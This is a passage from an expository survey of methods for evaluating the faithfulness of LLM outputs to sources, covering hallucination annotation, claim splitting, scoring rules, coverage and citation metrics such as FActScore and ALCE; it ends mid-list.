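Ding and colleagues credit the idea of separating out external knowledge to *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021). Two annotators read 600 summaries by the models BART and PEGASUS. They marked content missing from the article as "world knowledge" if they could verify it on Wikipedia and as an extrinsic error if they could not. The "world knowledge" category would also include D and the golf sentence. Agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 on BBC articles and 0.45 on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

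Cao and Wang argue that evaluators should treat world knowledge differently from errors, partly because models produce the two differently. In one summary, BART wrote "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City". The first name was correct but came from outside the source, and the opponent was wrong. BART had given "Wayne" a probability of 0.92 and the first part of "Manchester City" only 0.10. Across the summaries, the model often assigned higher probabilities to world knowledge than to extrinsic errors. This difference is useful for detecting errors, but it doesn't show whether readers want the extra information.

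Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, drew the line by what readers find acceptable. Eleven annotators marked spans in 660 summaries, ten for each of 66 passages, with these labels:

- **Questionable:** not clearly a hallucination, because "classification may differ depending on whom you ask".
- **Benign:** clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports, so that a reader finds it acceptable or welcome.
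- **Unwanted:** any other clear hallucination.

If the passage says that "President Biden" visited Japan and the summary says "Joe Biden", Bao and colleagues count the added first name as a benign hallucination. They count rounding a delay of 2 hours and 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours" as questionable. They also count "The University of Mississippi has a diverse student body" as benign when the passage gives the share of minority students and says that international students come from 90 nations. Under a definition that allows reasonable inference, this sentence might not be a hallucination.

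The benign label mixes the question of support with the reader's approval. For example, sentence C is unwanted because it contradicts the passage, but world knowledge supports it, and a reader who wants the right date may welcome it. The questionable label requires an annotator to predict whether other people would disagree, even though benchmark designers could ask those people directly.

The choice of labels to count has a large effect on the results. These are the shares of summaries that contained at least one hallucination of the kinds counted:

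| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 75.4% | 83.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of the ten models if only unwanted hallucinations count, but ties for seventh with Qwen2.5-7B if all three kinds count. Qwen2.5-7B is a much smaller model and produced far more unwanted hallucinations. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the summaries were unusually hard to judge, so the rates do not describe current systems.

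Annotators also agreed less when the intermediate labels were included. Alpha was 0.748 for distinguishing consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It fell to 0.679 when benign cases were grouped with consistent ones, and to 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third category. These figures come from a second round, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

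Ding and colleagues list four *FaithBench* sentences that they consider wrongly labelled. In one, the passage says only that this is the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary dates the shortlist to 2014. Every annotator marked this as consistent, although working out the year takes outside knowledge. In another, the passage mentions a day with five holes-in-one, which equalled a record from 2002. The summary wrongly says that one golfer tied the record with two. One of four annotators called this benign and two called it questionable.

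A third correction is less convincing. In the source passage, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", where the summary has "Syrian airspace". All the *FaithBench* annotators marked this as unwanted. Ding and colleagues relabel it as ambiguous because "its" could refer to more than one country. The natural reading is that Turkey warned the jet to leave Turkish airspace, so the original label is better. Four chosen examples also do not establish how often *FaithBench* is wrong.

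### Ambiguous labels and wrong labels

A disputed label may reflect a real difference between readers or an annotator's mistake. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tried to separate the two in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Four language models first judged every example. Where at least one model disagreed with the human label, three judge models checked its reasoning. Five of the researchers then inspected the remaining 344 examples, with two people reading each one.

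Seo and colleagues found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all the examples) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). The other 68 examples they inspected were model errors. An example counted as ambiguous if the two readers still disagreed after a further review or if either saw a debatable point. These percentages do not describe the original benchmarks, because Seo and colleagues had already filtered out many statements that a model classified as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and they did not inspect the examples where the models' answers matched the label.

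Missing knowledge was the main cause in 20.1% of the ambiguous cases. In one such case, the article refers to "United" and the statement to the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. A model treated the two as the same team, but an annotator who does not know the nickname could not. The main cause was contextual in another 37.7% of cases, linguistic in 29.6% and numerical in 10.1%, and a few cases had other causes.

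These proportions look very different from VeriGray's, where outside knowledge was far more common than linguistic ambiguity. This is partly because the categories do not match. Seo and colleagues count a statement as contextually ambiguous if it gives someone's full name and the document does not. In VeriGray, such a statement would normally be out-dependent, and Cao and Wang would call it world knowledge.

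Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of nine detectors, and MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth. Seo and colleagues plausibly conclude that poor labels can distort comparisons, but their method may have contributed to the drop. They looked for errors only where large language models disagreed with the human label, so the corrections probably favored models like those over MiniCheck. They left the four models used in the search out of the ranking, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

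The ambiguous cases also show that judge models differ in how much outside knowledge they allow. In the 32 cases where missing knowledge was the main cause of ambiguity, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 56% of the statements as supported, and Llama 3.3 70B accepted 94%. After Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, the figures fell to 38% and 72%. The sample is small, but relying on a judge model may set a benchmark's policy on outside knowledge without anyone having chosen it.

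### Three ways to handle the differences

The simplest policy is to forbid outside knowledge. This protects readers who have only the source and, in principle, gives every sentence a clear pass or fail, but people do not apply it uniformly. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to check claims against sections of Wikipedia without using external resources or world knowledge. The claims came from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine, such as whether sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. Agreement was low despite the instruction, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.361. Annotators disagreed about whether a section supported a claim or was neutral in 20,366 cases, and about whether it supported or refuted the claim in 6,248. Outside knowledge was not the only cause, since some of the disagreement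 came from overlooked evidence and vague claims.

Thorne and colleagues used a statistical method to choose one label for each item. In 2024, a team led by Glockner published a later version of the dataset, *AmbiFC*, which keeps the individual labels as information about disagreement. This preserves the difference between a claim that three of five people accept and one that all five accept, and models can learn to predict how the labels are distributed.

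Annotators can often tell which cases are difficult. *VeriTrail* (2025) compares its annotation with *AmbiFC*, where agreement (alpha) was 0.55 on items that annotators felt certain about and 0.21 on items where they reported uncertainty. In *VeriTrail*, alpha fell to 0.38 on claims that at least one annotator was unsure about. Asking annotators how certain they are is therefore an easy way to find items that need more annotators.

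Recorded disagreement does not distinguish mistakes from legitimate differences in interpretation, and Seo and colleagues found nearly as many wrong labels as ambiguous ones. It also depends on who the annotators are. If none of five annotators follows golf, all five may reject the sentence about Nicklaus, and no disagreement will be recorded. In the *FaithBench* pilot, annotators struggled with European sports terms, so Bao and colleagues removed such samples, which improves consistency but excludes some of the cases in which readers differ most.

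A separate category removes the need for a varied panel, because an annotator who looks up the green jacket can recognize that the sentence depends on it. It also lets each user decide which added facts to accept. A newspaper might allow a first name that the source omits, while a hospital might reject every addition. However, annotators have to look up facts outside the source as well as read it, and their answers can go out of date. Two researchers with similar training may also agree on a boundary that other people would draw elsewhere.

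Linguistic ambiguity needs separate treatment, since research cannot show which of two readings a writer intended. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists marked meeting-summary sentences that were worded too ambiguously to evaluate, and two experts made the final decisions. Cohen's kappa was about 0.73, so trained people can identify such sentences fairly consistently.

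For most benchmarks, the best of these options is a separate category for sentences that need outside knowledge, provided that annotators write down the missing fact and label true additions separately. A varied group should also label a sample independently, to check whether other readers draw the boundary in the same place. The benchmark can then publish two error rates, one that counts sentences needing outside knowledge as errors and one that doesn't.

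## From single claims to a whole text: parts, totals and omissions

Suppose a system is given the Curie passage and answers with three of the test sentences: "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She won the Chemistry prize in 1912. She was born in Warsaw." The passage supports A and B but not D. Whether the whole answer is faithful depends on how an evaluator combines the three verdicts. The evaluator also has to decide how finely to divide the text and whether to count omissions.

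### Spans, sentences, claims and whole texts

Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark the exact spans that lack support, but some faults, such as a missing warning, have no words to mark. VeriGray labels sentences, which a program can easily separate. In the AIS and BEGIN studies, annotators judged a whole reply at once. They saw every word in context, but their label doesn't show where an error is.

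A single sentence often mixes supported and unsupported content. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found an average of 4.4 pieces of information in each sentence that ChatGPT wrote, and 40% of the sentences contained both kinds. They therefore divided texts into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. For a response y with a list of atomic facts A_y and a knowledge source C, the score is

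f(y) = (number of facts in A_y that C supports) / |A_y|.

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Every fact has the same weight, so an error about a hobby lowers a biography's score as much as an error about a criminal conviction.

Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people. Annotators divided the texts into atomic facts, starting from a draft by InstructGPT, and a second group checked the facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%.

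These 2023 systems are long out of date, but their scores show that FActScore measures relevance as well as support. Annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the biography without checking it, and the published scores count those facts as failures. Excluding those facts, PerplexityAI's share of supported facts would be about 85%. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, so some of the facts counted as failures may have been accurate copies.

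### What splitting loses

Splitting works only if the pieces keep the meaning of the original sentence. The Curie passage contradicts "Marie Curie won the Chemistry prize in 1903". A program could split this into "Marie Curie won the Chemistry prize" and "Marie Curie won a prize in 1903". The passage supports both, because splitting removed the false link between the Chemistry prize and 1903.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also create errors. For example, a leave policy may let employees carry over leave if their manager agrees, and a summary may repeat this faithfully in one sentence. If splitting that sentence produces the claim "Employees may carry over leave", the condition is lost, and a checker would reject part of a sentence that the policy fully supports.

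A claim extracted from a text may no longer show whom it is about. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that wrongly credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the extracted claim is just "Ann Jansson won a medal", a page about someone else with that name can appear to confirm it. Replacing "she" with a name is often enough for an explicature, but here the name could refer to more than one person.

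Gunjal and Durrett propose checking "molecular facts" instead, which have to meet two criteria:

- **Decontextuality:** the reworded claim meets Choi and colleagues' condition for decontextualization, so it keeps its meaning when read alone.
- **Minimality:** among the rewordings that achieve this, the evaluator chooses the one that the largest number of documents fully support.

"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than a version that adds her date of birth and club, because many documents about her omit those details. A checker could then reject a correct claim because of something the evaluator had added. Gunjal and Durrett judged that one simple rewriting prompt added unnecessary facts to 9.6% of claims, while a more restrictive prompt did so for 1.7%.

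They also tested the idea on 726 claims from generated biographies of people who share a name. A checker succeeded if it agreed with the human label and based its verdict on the right person's page, which it did for 68.7% of the atomic claims and 74.7% of the molecular ones. The simple prompt did slightly better, at 76.2%, but in a manual check of 25 claims only 16% of its rewordings were minimal, compared with 52% of the molecular facts. The checker still missed most of the claims that people had labelled unsupported, recognizing 22.4% in atomic form and 38.8% in molecular form.

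Claims that are each supported can also mislead together when they are about different people with the same name. If a biography combines facts about Dick Hanley the swimmer with facts about Dick Hanley the footballer, each fact will have a page that supports it, but the biography as a whole won't describe any real person. Specifying the right Hanley in every claim exposes the mistake.

In Reiter's basketball report, two sentences are each accurate, but their order suggests that Isaiah Thomas played for the Grizzlies. A checker that receives one claim at a time cannot detect this, so someone also has to judge the text as a whole.

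### The conjunctive rule and the average

Let s_i be 1 if the source supports part i of a text and 0 if it does not. The conjunctive rule gives a text with n parts the score min(s_1, …, s_n), so one unsupported part makes the whole text unfaithful. The average gives it (s_1 + … + s_n)/n. The answer made up of A, B and D scores min(1, 1, 0) = 0 under the conjunctive rule and 2/3 under the average.

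The best argument for the average is that it distinguishes a nearly correct text from a mostly invented one. Min and colleagues compare two biographies in which Wikipedia supports 66.7% and 10% of the facts, respectively, and the conjunctive rule gives both a score of 0.

An advantage of the conjunctive rule is that its result does not depend on the size of the parts, as long as splitting preserves meaning. For example, if a text consists of A and C, and the passage contradicts C's date of 1911, the average by sentence is 0.5. If each sentence is split into one claim about the prize and another about the year, three of the four claims have support and the average rises to 0.75. The conjunctive rule gives 0 in both cases. In practice, the number of claims varies with the splitting method. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which the average per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9.

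The conjunctive rule penalizes long texts. If a source supports each sentence with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it supports all ten sentences of a text with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. About 40% of such texts would fail, even though the source supports 95% of sentences overall. A system that writes only three sentences, each supported with probability 0.90, would pass 73% of the time. The conjunctive rule therefore ranks this system higher, while averaging over sentences ranks it lower. In practice, errors tend to occur together because one mistake can lead to others, so more texts are error-free than this calculation suggests.

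According to Bang and colleagues, HaluEval 2.0 reports both the proportion of hallucinated statements in each response and the share of responses with at least one.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, combine elements of both rules in a detector called HallDetect. A small language model first copies out the claims in a response. The system then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, up to 31 extracts in total, and an NLI model compares every claim with every extract. The score for a claim c is

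Score(c) = max P(entailment) − max P(contradiction),

where the system takes each maximum separately over all the extracts. The response's hallucination score is 1 minus the geometric mean of its claim scores, and the threshold for flagging it is 0.5. If any claim scores zero or less, the response automatically gets the worst possible score, 1.

One clearly contradicted claim is therefore enough to flag a response. Claims that the source does not mention, such as D, score slightly above or below zero. Suppose three claims score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is 0.43, so the hallucination score is 0.57 and the system flags the response. If the system used the ordinary average, 0.63, it would not flag the response.

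If nine claims score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, HallDetect's geometric mean is 0.72 and its hallucination score is only 0.28, so the unsupported claim is missed. HallDetect thus applies the conjunctive rule to contradictions, but a plausible addition can still go undetected in a long text. On three of four benchmarks, it outperformed other methods that run on similarly modest hardware. Oukelmoun and colleagues have not yet compared it with MiniCheck, which they consider the most similar existing detector.

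### Whether annotators apply the conjunctive rule

Many benchmarks give each summary a single label, and their designers assume that this label follows the conjunctive rule. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Averaging Bias* (July 2026) because they suspected that annotators accept a summary when most of its sentences are faithful. They had five judge models label each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then calculated how strongly the minimum and the mean of these labels correlated with each benchmark's own summary labels.

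If annotators follow the conjunctive rule and a judge makes no mistakes, the minimum always matches the label, so its correlation is 1 and the mean does worse. A judge's mistakes can reverse this, because wrongly rejecting one sentence changes a summary's minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers its mean only a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the judge error rate at which the mean would overtake the minimum, assuming annotators follow the rule. It was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On DiverSumm and HaluEval, no error rate below 50% would let the mean overtake the minimum.

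In each cell, the first number is the correlation with the minimum and the second is the correlation with the mean:

| Judge model | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
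| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean performed better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, it performed better for only three of the five, mostly by 0.03 or less.

The researchers also looked at summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five judges had rejected the same sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful on AggreFact-CNN, 40% on AggreFact-Other, 7% on DiverSumm and 14% on HaluEval. A manual review of up to 25 summaries per benchmark found that 10 of 13 rejected sentences were unfaithful on AggreFact-CNN, 22 of 28 on AggreFact-Other, 5 of 10 on DiverSumm and 24 of 27 on HaluEval. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, whereas in the source the manager was six games away from the title. Other confirmed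 cases were leftover web text, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", which is a less serious error.

The two benchmarks with the clearest correlations are poor evidence about annotators. In a sample of 25 texts from AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sentences were fragments or too unclear to label, mainly because many of the texts are claims and answers that the software split badly. Only texts that mix faithful and unfaithful sentences can distinguish between the two rules, and by the human labels, only one of the 25 texts had such a mix.

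The problem with HaluEval is that people did not label its summaries. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* lists ChatGPT as HaluEval's annotator. To build the summary data, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 news articles with their reference summaries, had ChatGPT write two hallucinated versions of each summary, and had it choose the more plausible one. The label only records whether a summary is the original reference or ChatGPT's hallucinated version. People did label another part of the benchmark, 5,000 ChatGPT replies to general requests, but Zhang and colleagues used only the summaries.

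The HaluEval correlations therefore cannot show how people judge a summary and may simply reflect how Li and colleagues made the data. An invented summary may well contain several unsupported sentences, while a reference summary often contains only one. The mean separates these two cases better than the minimum, which is 0 for both.

AggreFact-CNN has weaknesses too. Zhang and colleagues state that the judges' error rates are below the limits even allowing for sampling error, but their detailed figures contradict this, since every judge's 95% confidence interval on AggreFact-CNN extends above 17.5%. Also, 300 of the 1,017 labels come from CLIFF, whose annotators marked individual words and gave no whole-summary verdicts that could be averaged. The benchmark's makers applied the conjunctive rule to those marks themselves.

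A further experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. It uses 4,903 human-labelled sentences from TofuEval and 5,367 from MSumBench. A model split each sentence into about five smaller claims, and the five judges checked them. The mean correlated better with the human label in all ten comparisons, by between 0.029 and 0.160. Annotators had accepted one sentence that said a resolution passed unanimously, although the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". But judge errors may explain part of the difference. The researchers reviewed 20 accepted sentences that contained a claim all five judges had rejected, and confirmed an error in only nine of them.

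Even if the mean clearly performed better, that would not prove that annotators average. Suppose an annotator applies the conjunctive rule but has an even chance of overlooking each unsupported sentence. A summary with one such sentence would pass half the time, and a summary with three would pass one time in eight. The labels would therefore depend on the number of errors, much as they would if the annotator were averaging. Labelling each sentence separately would help in either case, because errors would be harder to miss and a formula would combine the labels.

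The manual reviews show that some texts labelled faithful contain unsupported claims. When scored against these labels, a detector that ignores small errors can appear more accurate than one that applies the conjunctive rule.

### When an omission changes the meaning

Suppose someone asks "Who won the 1903 Physics prize?" and a system replies with sentence A, "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903." The passage supports every part of A, so the reply gets full marks under both rules. But the reply names only one of the three winners in the passage. The person asking would normally expect a complete answer, and so will conclude that Curie won the prize alone.

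The reply is faithful under the definition that Maynez and colleagues use because it contains no unsupported words, but an annotator following the AIS guidelines could reject it for leaving out important context. The two judgments differ because the reply implies that nobody else won, which the passage contradicts. If the question had been "What did Marie Curie win in 1903?", the same sentence would not imply this. An evaluator who wants to count such implications can write them out as claims and check them like any others.

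In other cases, leaving out a few words changes the claim itself. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- **Generic:** the conclusion is about a whole category and gives no quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
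- **Present tense:** a result about what happened in a sample becomes a statement about what happens in general.
- **Action guiding:** a finding becomes a recommendation.

Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B had broad conclusions more often than the original texts did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model, the prompt and the set of texts. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier.

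Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of medical articles with summaries experts wrote for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio overstates the ratio of probabilities when the outcome is common, as it was here for several models.

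A summary that drops "in 75% of participants" makes a stronger claim than its source. If the source does not support that claim, the summary is unfaithful, and no separate rule about omissions is needed. Peters and Chin-Yee counted every shift from a narrow conclusion to a broad one as an overgeneralization, without assessing whether the evidence justified it. Some of these shifts may be acceptable inferences. For example, a reader could reasonably infer that a drug lowers blood pressure from a report that it did so in a large trial. Peters and Chin-Yee's figures are therefore probably higher than the rate of unfaithful summaries.

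### Measuring coverage

A text can also leave out important facts even if everything it says is correct. Min and colleagues print a biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the line of succession and was declared illegitimate, but not how she then became queen. Its FActScore is high because, as Lage and Ostermann also point out, the score measures precision and not recall. Precision is the share of a text's claims that the source supports. Recall, or coverage, is the share of the relevant facts that the text correctly states.

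To measure coverage, an evaluator needs a list of the relevant facts, which rarely exists for a news article or a collection of web pages. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 racing because timing data make such a list possible. The benchmark has 7,253 tasks based on 157 races. In a typical task, a model receives the data and has to explain an "undercut", in which a driver stops for new tyres before a rival to gain time. The list for this task contains the lap on which each driver stopped, whether the move worked and how much time it gained.

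A language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program checked them against the data. Santillana combined precision P and coverage R into the usual F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), for a sample of tasks in English, Spanish and Portuguese:

| Model | Precision, Portuguese | Coverage, Portuguese | F1, Portuguese | F1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.805 |
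| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 0.555 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.598 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 0.858 |

Grok 4.3 ranked first on precision and last on F1 in Portuguese, but first on F1 in English. Its Portuguese ranks depend on tiny differences, as it was 0.001 ahead of GPT-5.5 on precision and 0.009 behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on F1. Its English score is not fully comparable with most of the others, because a content filter blocked about a third of the English tasks for Grok and DeepSeek.

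Claude Sonnet 4.6's result in Portuguese is much stronger evidence that coverage matters. The model was the least precise of the six, but it had the highest F1 by a wide margin because it stated 84% of the relevant facts, while the others stated about half.

Santillana also asked five of the models, in English, to state every fact that the data supported. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that low coverage is not just a result of the prompt. But it is strange that coverage fell so much when the models were told to include more, and a scoring fault may be partly responsible. Santillana reports that an earlier run had counted failed extractions as zero, which briefly reversed a ranking.

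A test with weather forecasts gave a similar but milder result. The most precise model in each language did not have the best coverage. A text with high precision in these tests can also still contain invented claims, because the program checks only certain types of claim. One explanation got a perfect precision score even though it named a driver who was not in the input data.

### Why coverage should be a separate measure

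Santillana argues that precision is only half of what "faithful" should mean, since a model can score well by stating one safe fact. This is a real danger, as Min and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar FActScores even though GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's only 37. But including coverage in the definition of faithfulness would cause other problems.

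Coverage depends on what the user wants. Sentence A gives only one of the three names needed to answer "Who won the 1903 Physics prize?", but it fully answers "What did Marie Curie win in 1903?" Its relation to the passage is the same in both cases. A summary is also supposed to leave out most of its source, whereas a copy of the source would have the highest possible coverage.

A combined score also hides the information that some users need most. A system with a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72, and so does a system with those figures reversed, but 10% of the first system's claims are unsupported, compared with 40% of the second's. A doctor may prefer the system with fewer unsupported claims, while an editor who checks everything may prefer the one with higher coverage.

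When the measures are separate, people may look only at precision, which encourages systems to say as little as possible. Publishing both figures together reduces this risk. A benchmark can also require an answer to meet the user's request before it counts, as FACTS Grounding does. Neither approach measures citation recall, which is the share of a text's statements that its citations support.

When no complete list of relevant facts exists, Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of facts per response and the share of prompts that a system declines to answer. These numbers are easy to collect and show whether a system achieves its precision by saying little. They would not reveal the problem with the biography of Mary I, which contains plenty of facts but omits the one that explains how she became queen.

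## Citations: whether the cited passage supports the sentence

A system can report its retrieved documents correctly and still send the reader to the wrong one. Suppose a search for Marie Curie's prizes returns three passages, one of which repeats the wrong date from the test case:

- P1: Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel.
- P2: Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912.
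- P3: Pierre Curie taught physics in Paris.

If the answer cites P1 for "She won the Chemistry prize in 1912", the sentence is faithful to the retrieved passages because P2 supports it, but a reader who follows the citation finds a passage about a different prize. When a system chooses and displays its sources, the passages cited for each sentence have to support that sentence. The system can also cite passages that add nothing, which wastes the reader's time even when the sentence is supported.

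### Citation recall and citation precision

The two standard measures come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, a study of search engines that write an answer and cite web pages for it. Citation recall is the share of sentences whose citations, taken together, fully support them. It covers only sentences that need verification, and annotators decide on support with the AIS test. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence:

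precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

N is the number of citations in the response, and T_fs is the number that fully support their sentence. T_ps is the number that support part of their sentence, counted only when no single citation supports the whole sentence but its citations together do. This lets a system combine sources. For example, if one page shows that cycling is good for the heart and another shows that it lowers cholesterol, a sentence that mentions both benefits needs both pages.

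Recall alone would be easy to maximize, since a system could cite every page on the web for every sentence. Precision penalizes that. An answer with four sentences and five citations shows how the two measures work:

| Sentence | Cites | Do its citations support it? | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | P1, P3 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| She won the Chemistry prize in 1912. | P1 | No | 0 of 1 |
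| Her Chemistry prize came nine years after her Physics prize. | P1, P2 | Yes, but only together | 2 of 2 |
| She was born in Warsaw. | Nothing | No | None to count |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. The retrieved passages support three of the four sentences, so a faithfulness score that ignored the citations would be 75%.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. Systems answer questions from Wikipedia or a large web collection and cite 100-word passages. Nine of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed reused ALCE, more than reused any other benchmark.

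An NLI model replaces the annotators. Let φ(p, s) be 1 if the model finds that the text p entails the sentence s, and 0 otherwise. A sentence s with the set of cited passages C has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1, where the model reads all the passages in C as one text. A citation c is irrelevant if and only if

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C \ {c}, s) = 1.

A citation c is irrelevant if c alone does not entail the sentence and the other citations entail it without c. A citation is precise if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. If the NLI model makes no mistakes, ALCE also gives the Curie answer 50% and 60%.

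The two definitions can give different precision scores when citations overlap. Suppose the search also returns P4, which repeats the 1903 date, and the third sentence cites P1, P2 and P4. Each passage supports part of the sentence, so all three citations count under Liu, Zhang and Liang's definition, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. Under ALCE, P1 is irrelevant because P2 and P4 together support the sentence, and P4 is irrelevant because P1 and P2 do too, so precision is 2/6, or 33%. But if the system deleted both P1 and P4, the remaining citation would not fully support the sentence.

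Gao and colleagues did not want to penalize redundant citations, because people often cite several sources to add credibility. However, their formula still penalizes redundant citations that support only part of the sentence. They acknowledge this limitation and explain that no available model could recognize partial support. ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it.

This probably explains much of the gap in how often ALCE's recall and precision verdicts match human judgments. They matched 85.1% of the time for recall (kappa 0.698) but only 77.6% for precision (kappa 0.525). People agreed with only 66.1% of ALCE's "irrelevant" labels.

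ALCE's scores become less reliable when a system uses them to choose its answers. In one test, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and a program kept the one with the highest automatic recall. Automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but recall as judged by human annotators rose from 74.7% to 79.3%, about half as much.

A system can also get nearly perfect citation scores by copying. Returning the top retrieved passage as the answer and citing that passage scored 99.4% on both citation measures. ALCE therefore measures correctness and fluency too. Copying lowered correctness only from 40.4% to 35.1%, but it lowered the fluency score from 66.6 to 20.8.

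### Other definitions of a supported answer

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers a question and adds one exact quotation from a web page. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It is supported if the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true.

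An answer can fail either test. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. Its quotation supported this claim, but the answer did not explain why, so raters marked it as supported but not plausible.

The instructions also told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they "happen to know the answer is false". This departs from AIS, which separates support from truth. If an answer said "She won the Chemistry prize in 1912" and quoted P2, a rater who trusts the passage would mark it as supported, while one who remembers the correct year would not.

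*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) uses AIS. A system receives a question and returns a short answer with a pointer to one paragraph of Wikipedia. Five raters apply the two-stage AIS test, so an answer fails if it is unclear or unsupported. The system's score is the share of answers that a majority of raters accept.

The automatic version, AutoAIS, gives an NLI model the paragraph, the question and the answer, and counts an entailment probability of at least 0.5 as a pass. AutoAIS and human scores correlated at 0.96 across systems. The correlation on individual questions was much lower and varied between systems, so AutoAIS is better for ranking systems than for checking a particular answer.

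Bohnet and colleagues also found that a system could answer more questions correctly but have worse citations. A model that produced both an answer and a web address from memory exactly matched the reference answer 50.1% of the time, compared with 41.1% for a system that retrieved passages first. But raters found 46.0% of the first system's answers attributable, compared with 65.5% of the second's.

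None of these definitions distinguishes a passage that contradicts the sentence from one that is merely silent. AttrScore does. It is the framework of Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, and it has three labels:

- **Attributable:** the reference fully supports the answer.
- **Extrapolatory:** the reference does not contain enough information to support the answer.
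- **Contradictory:** the answer contradicts the reference.

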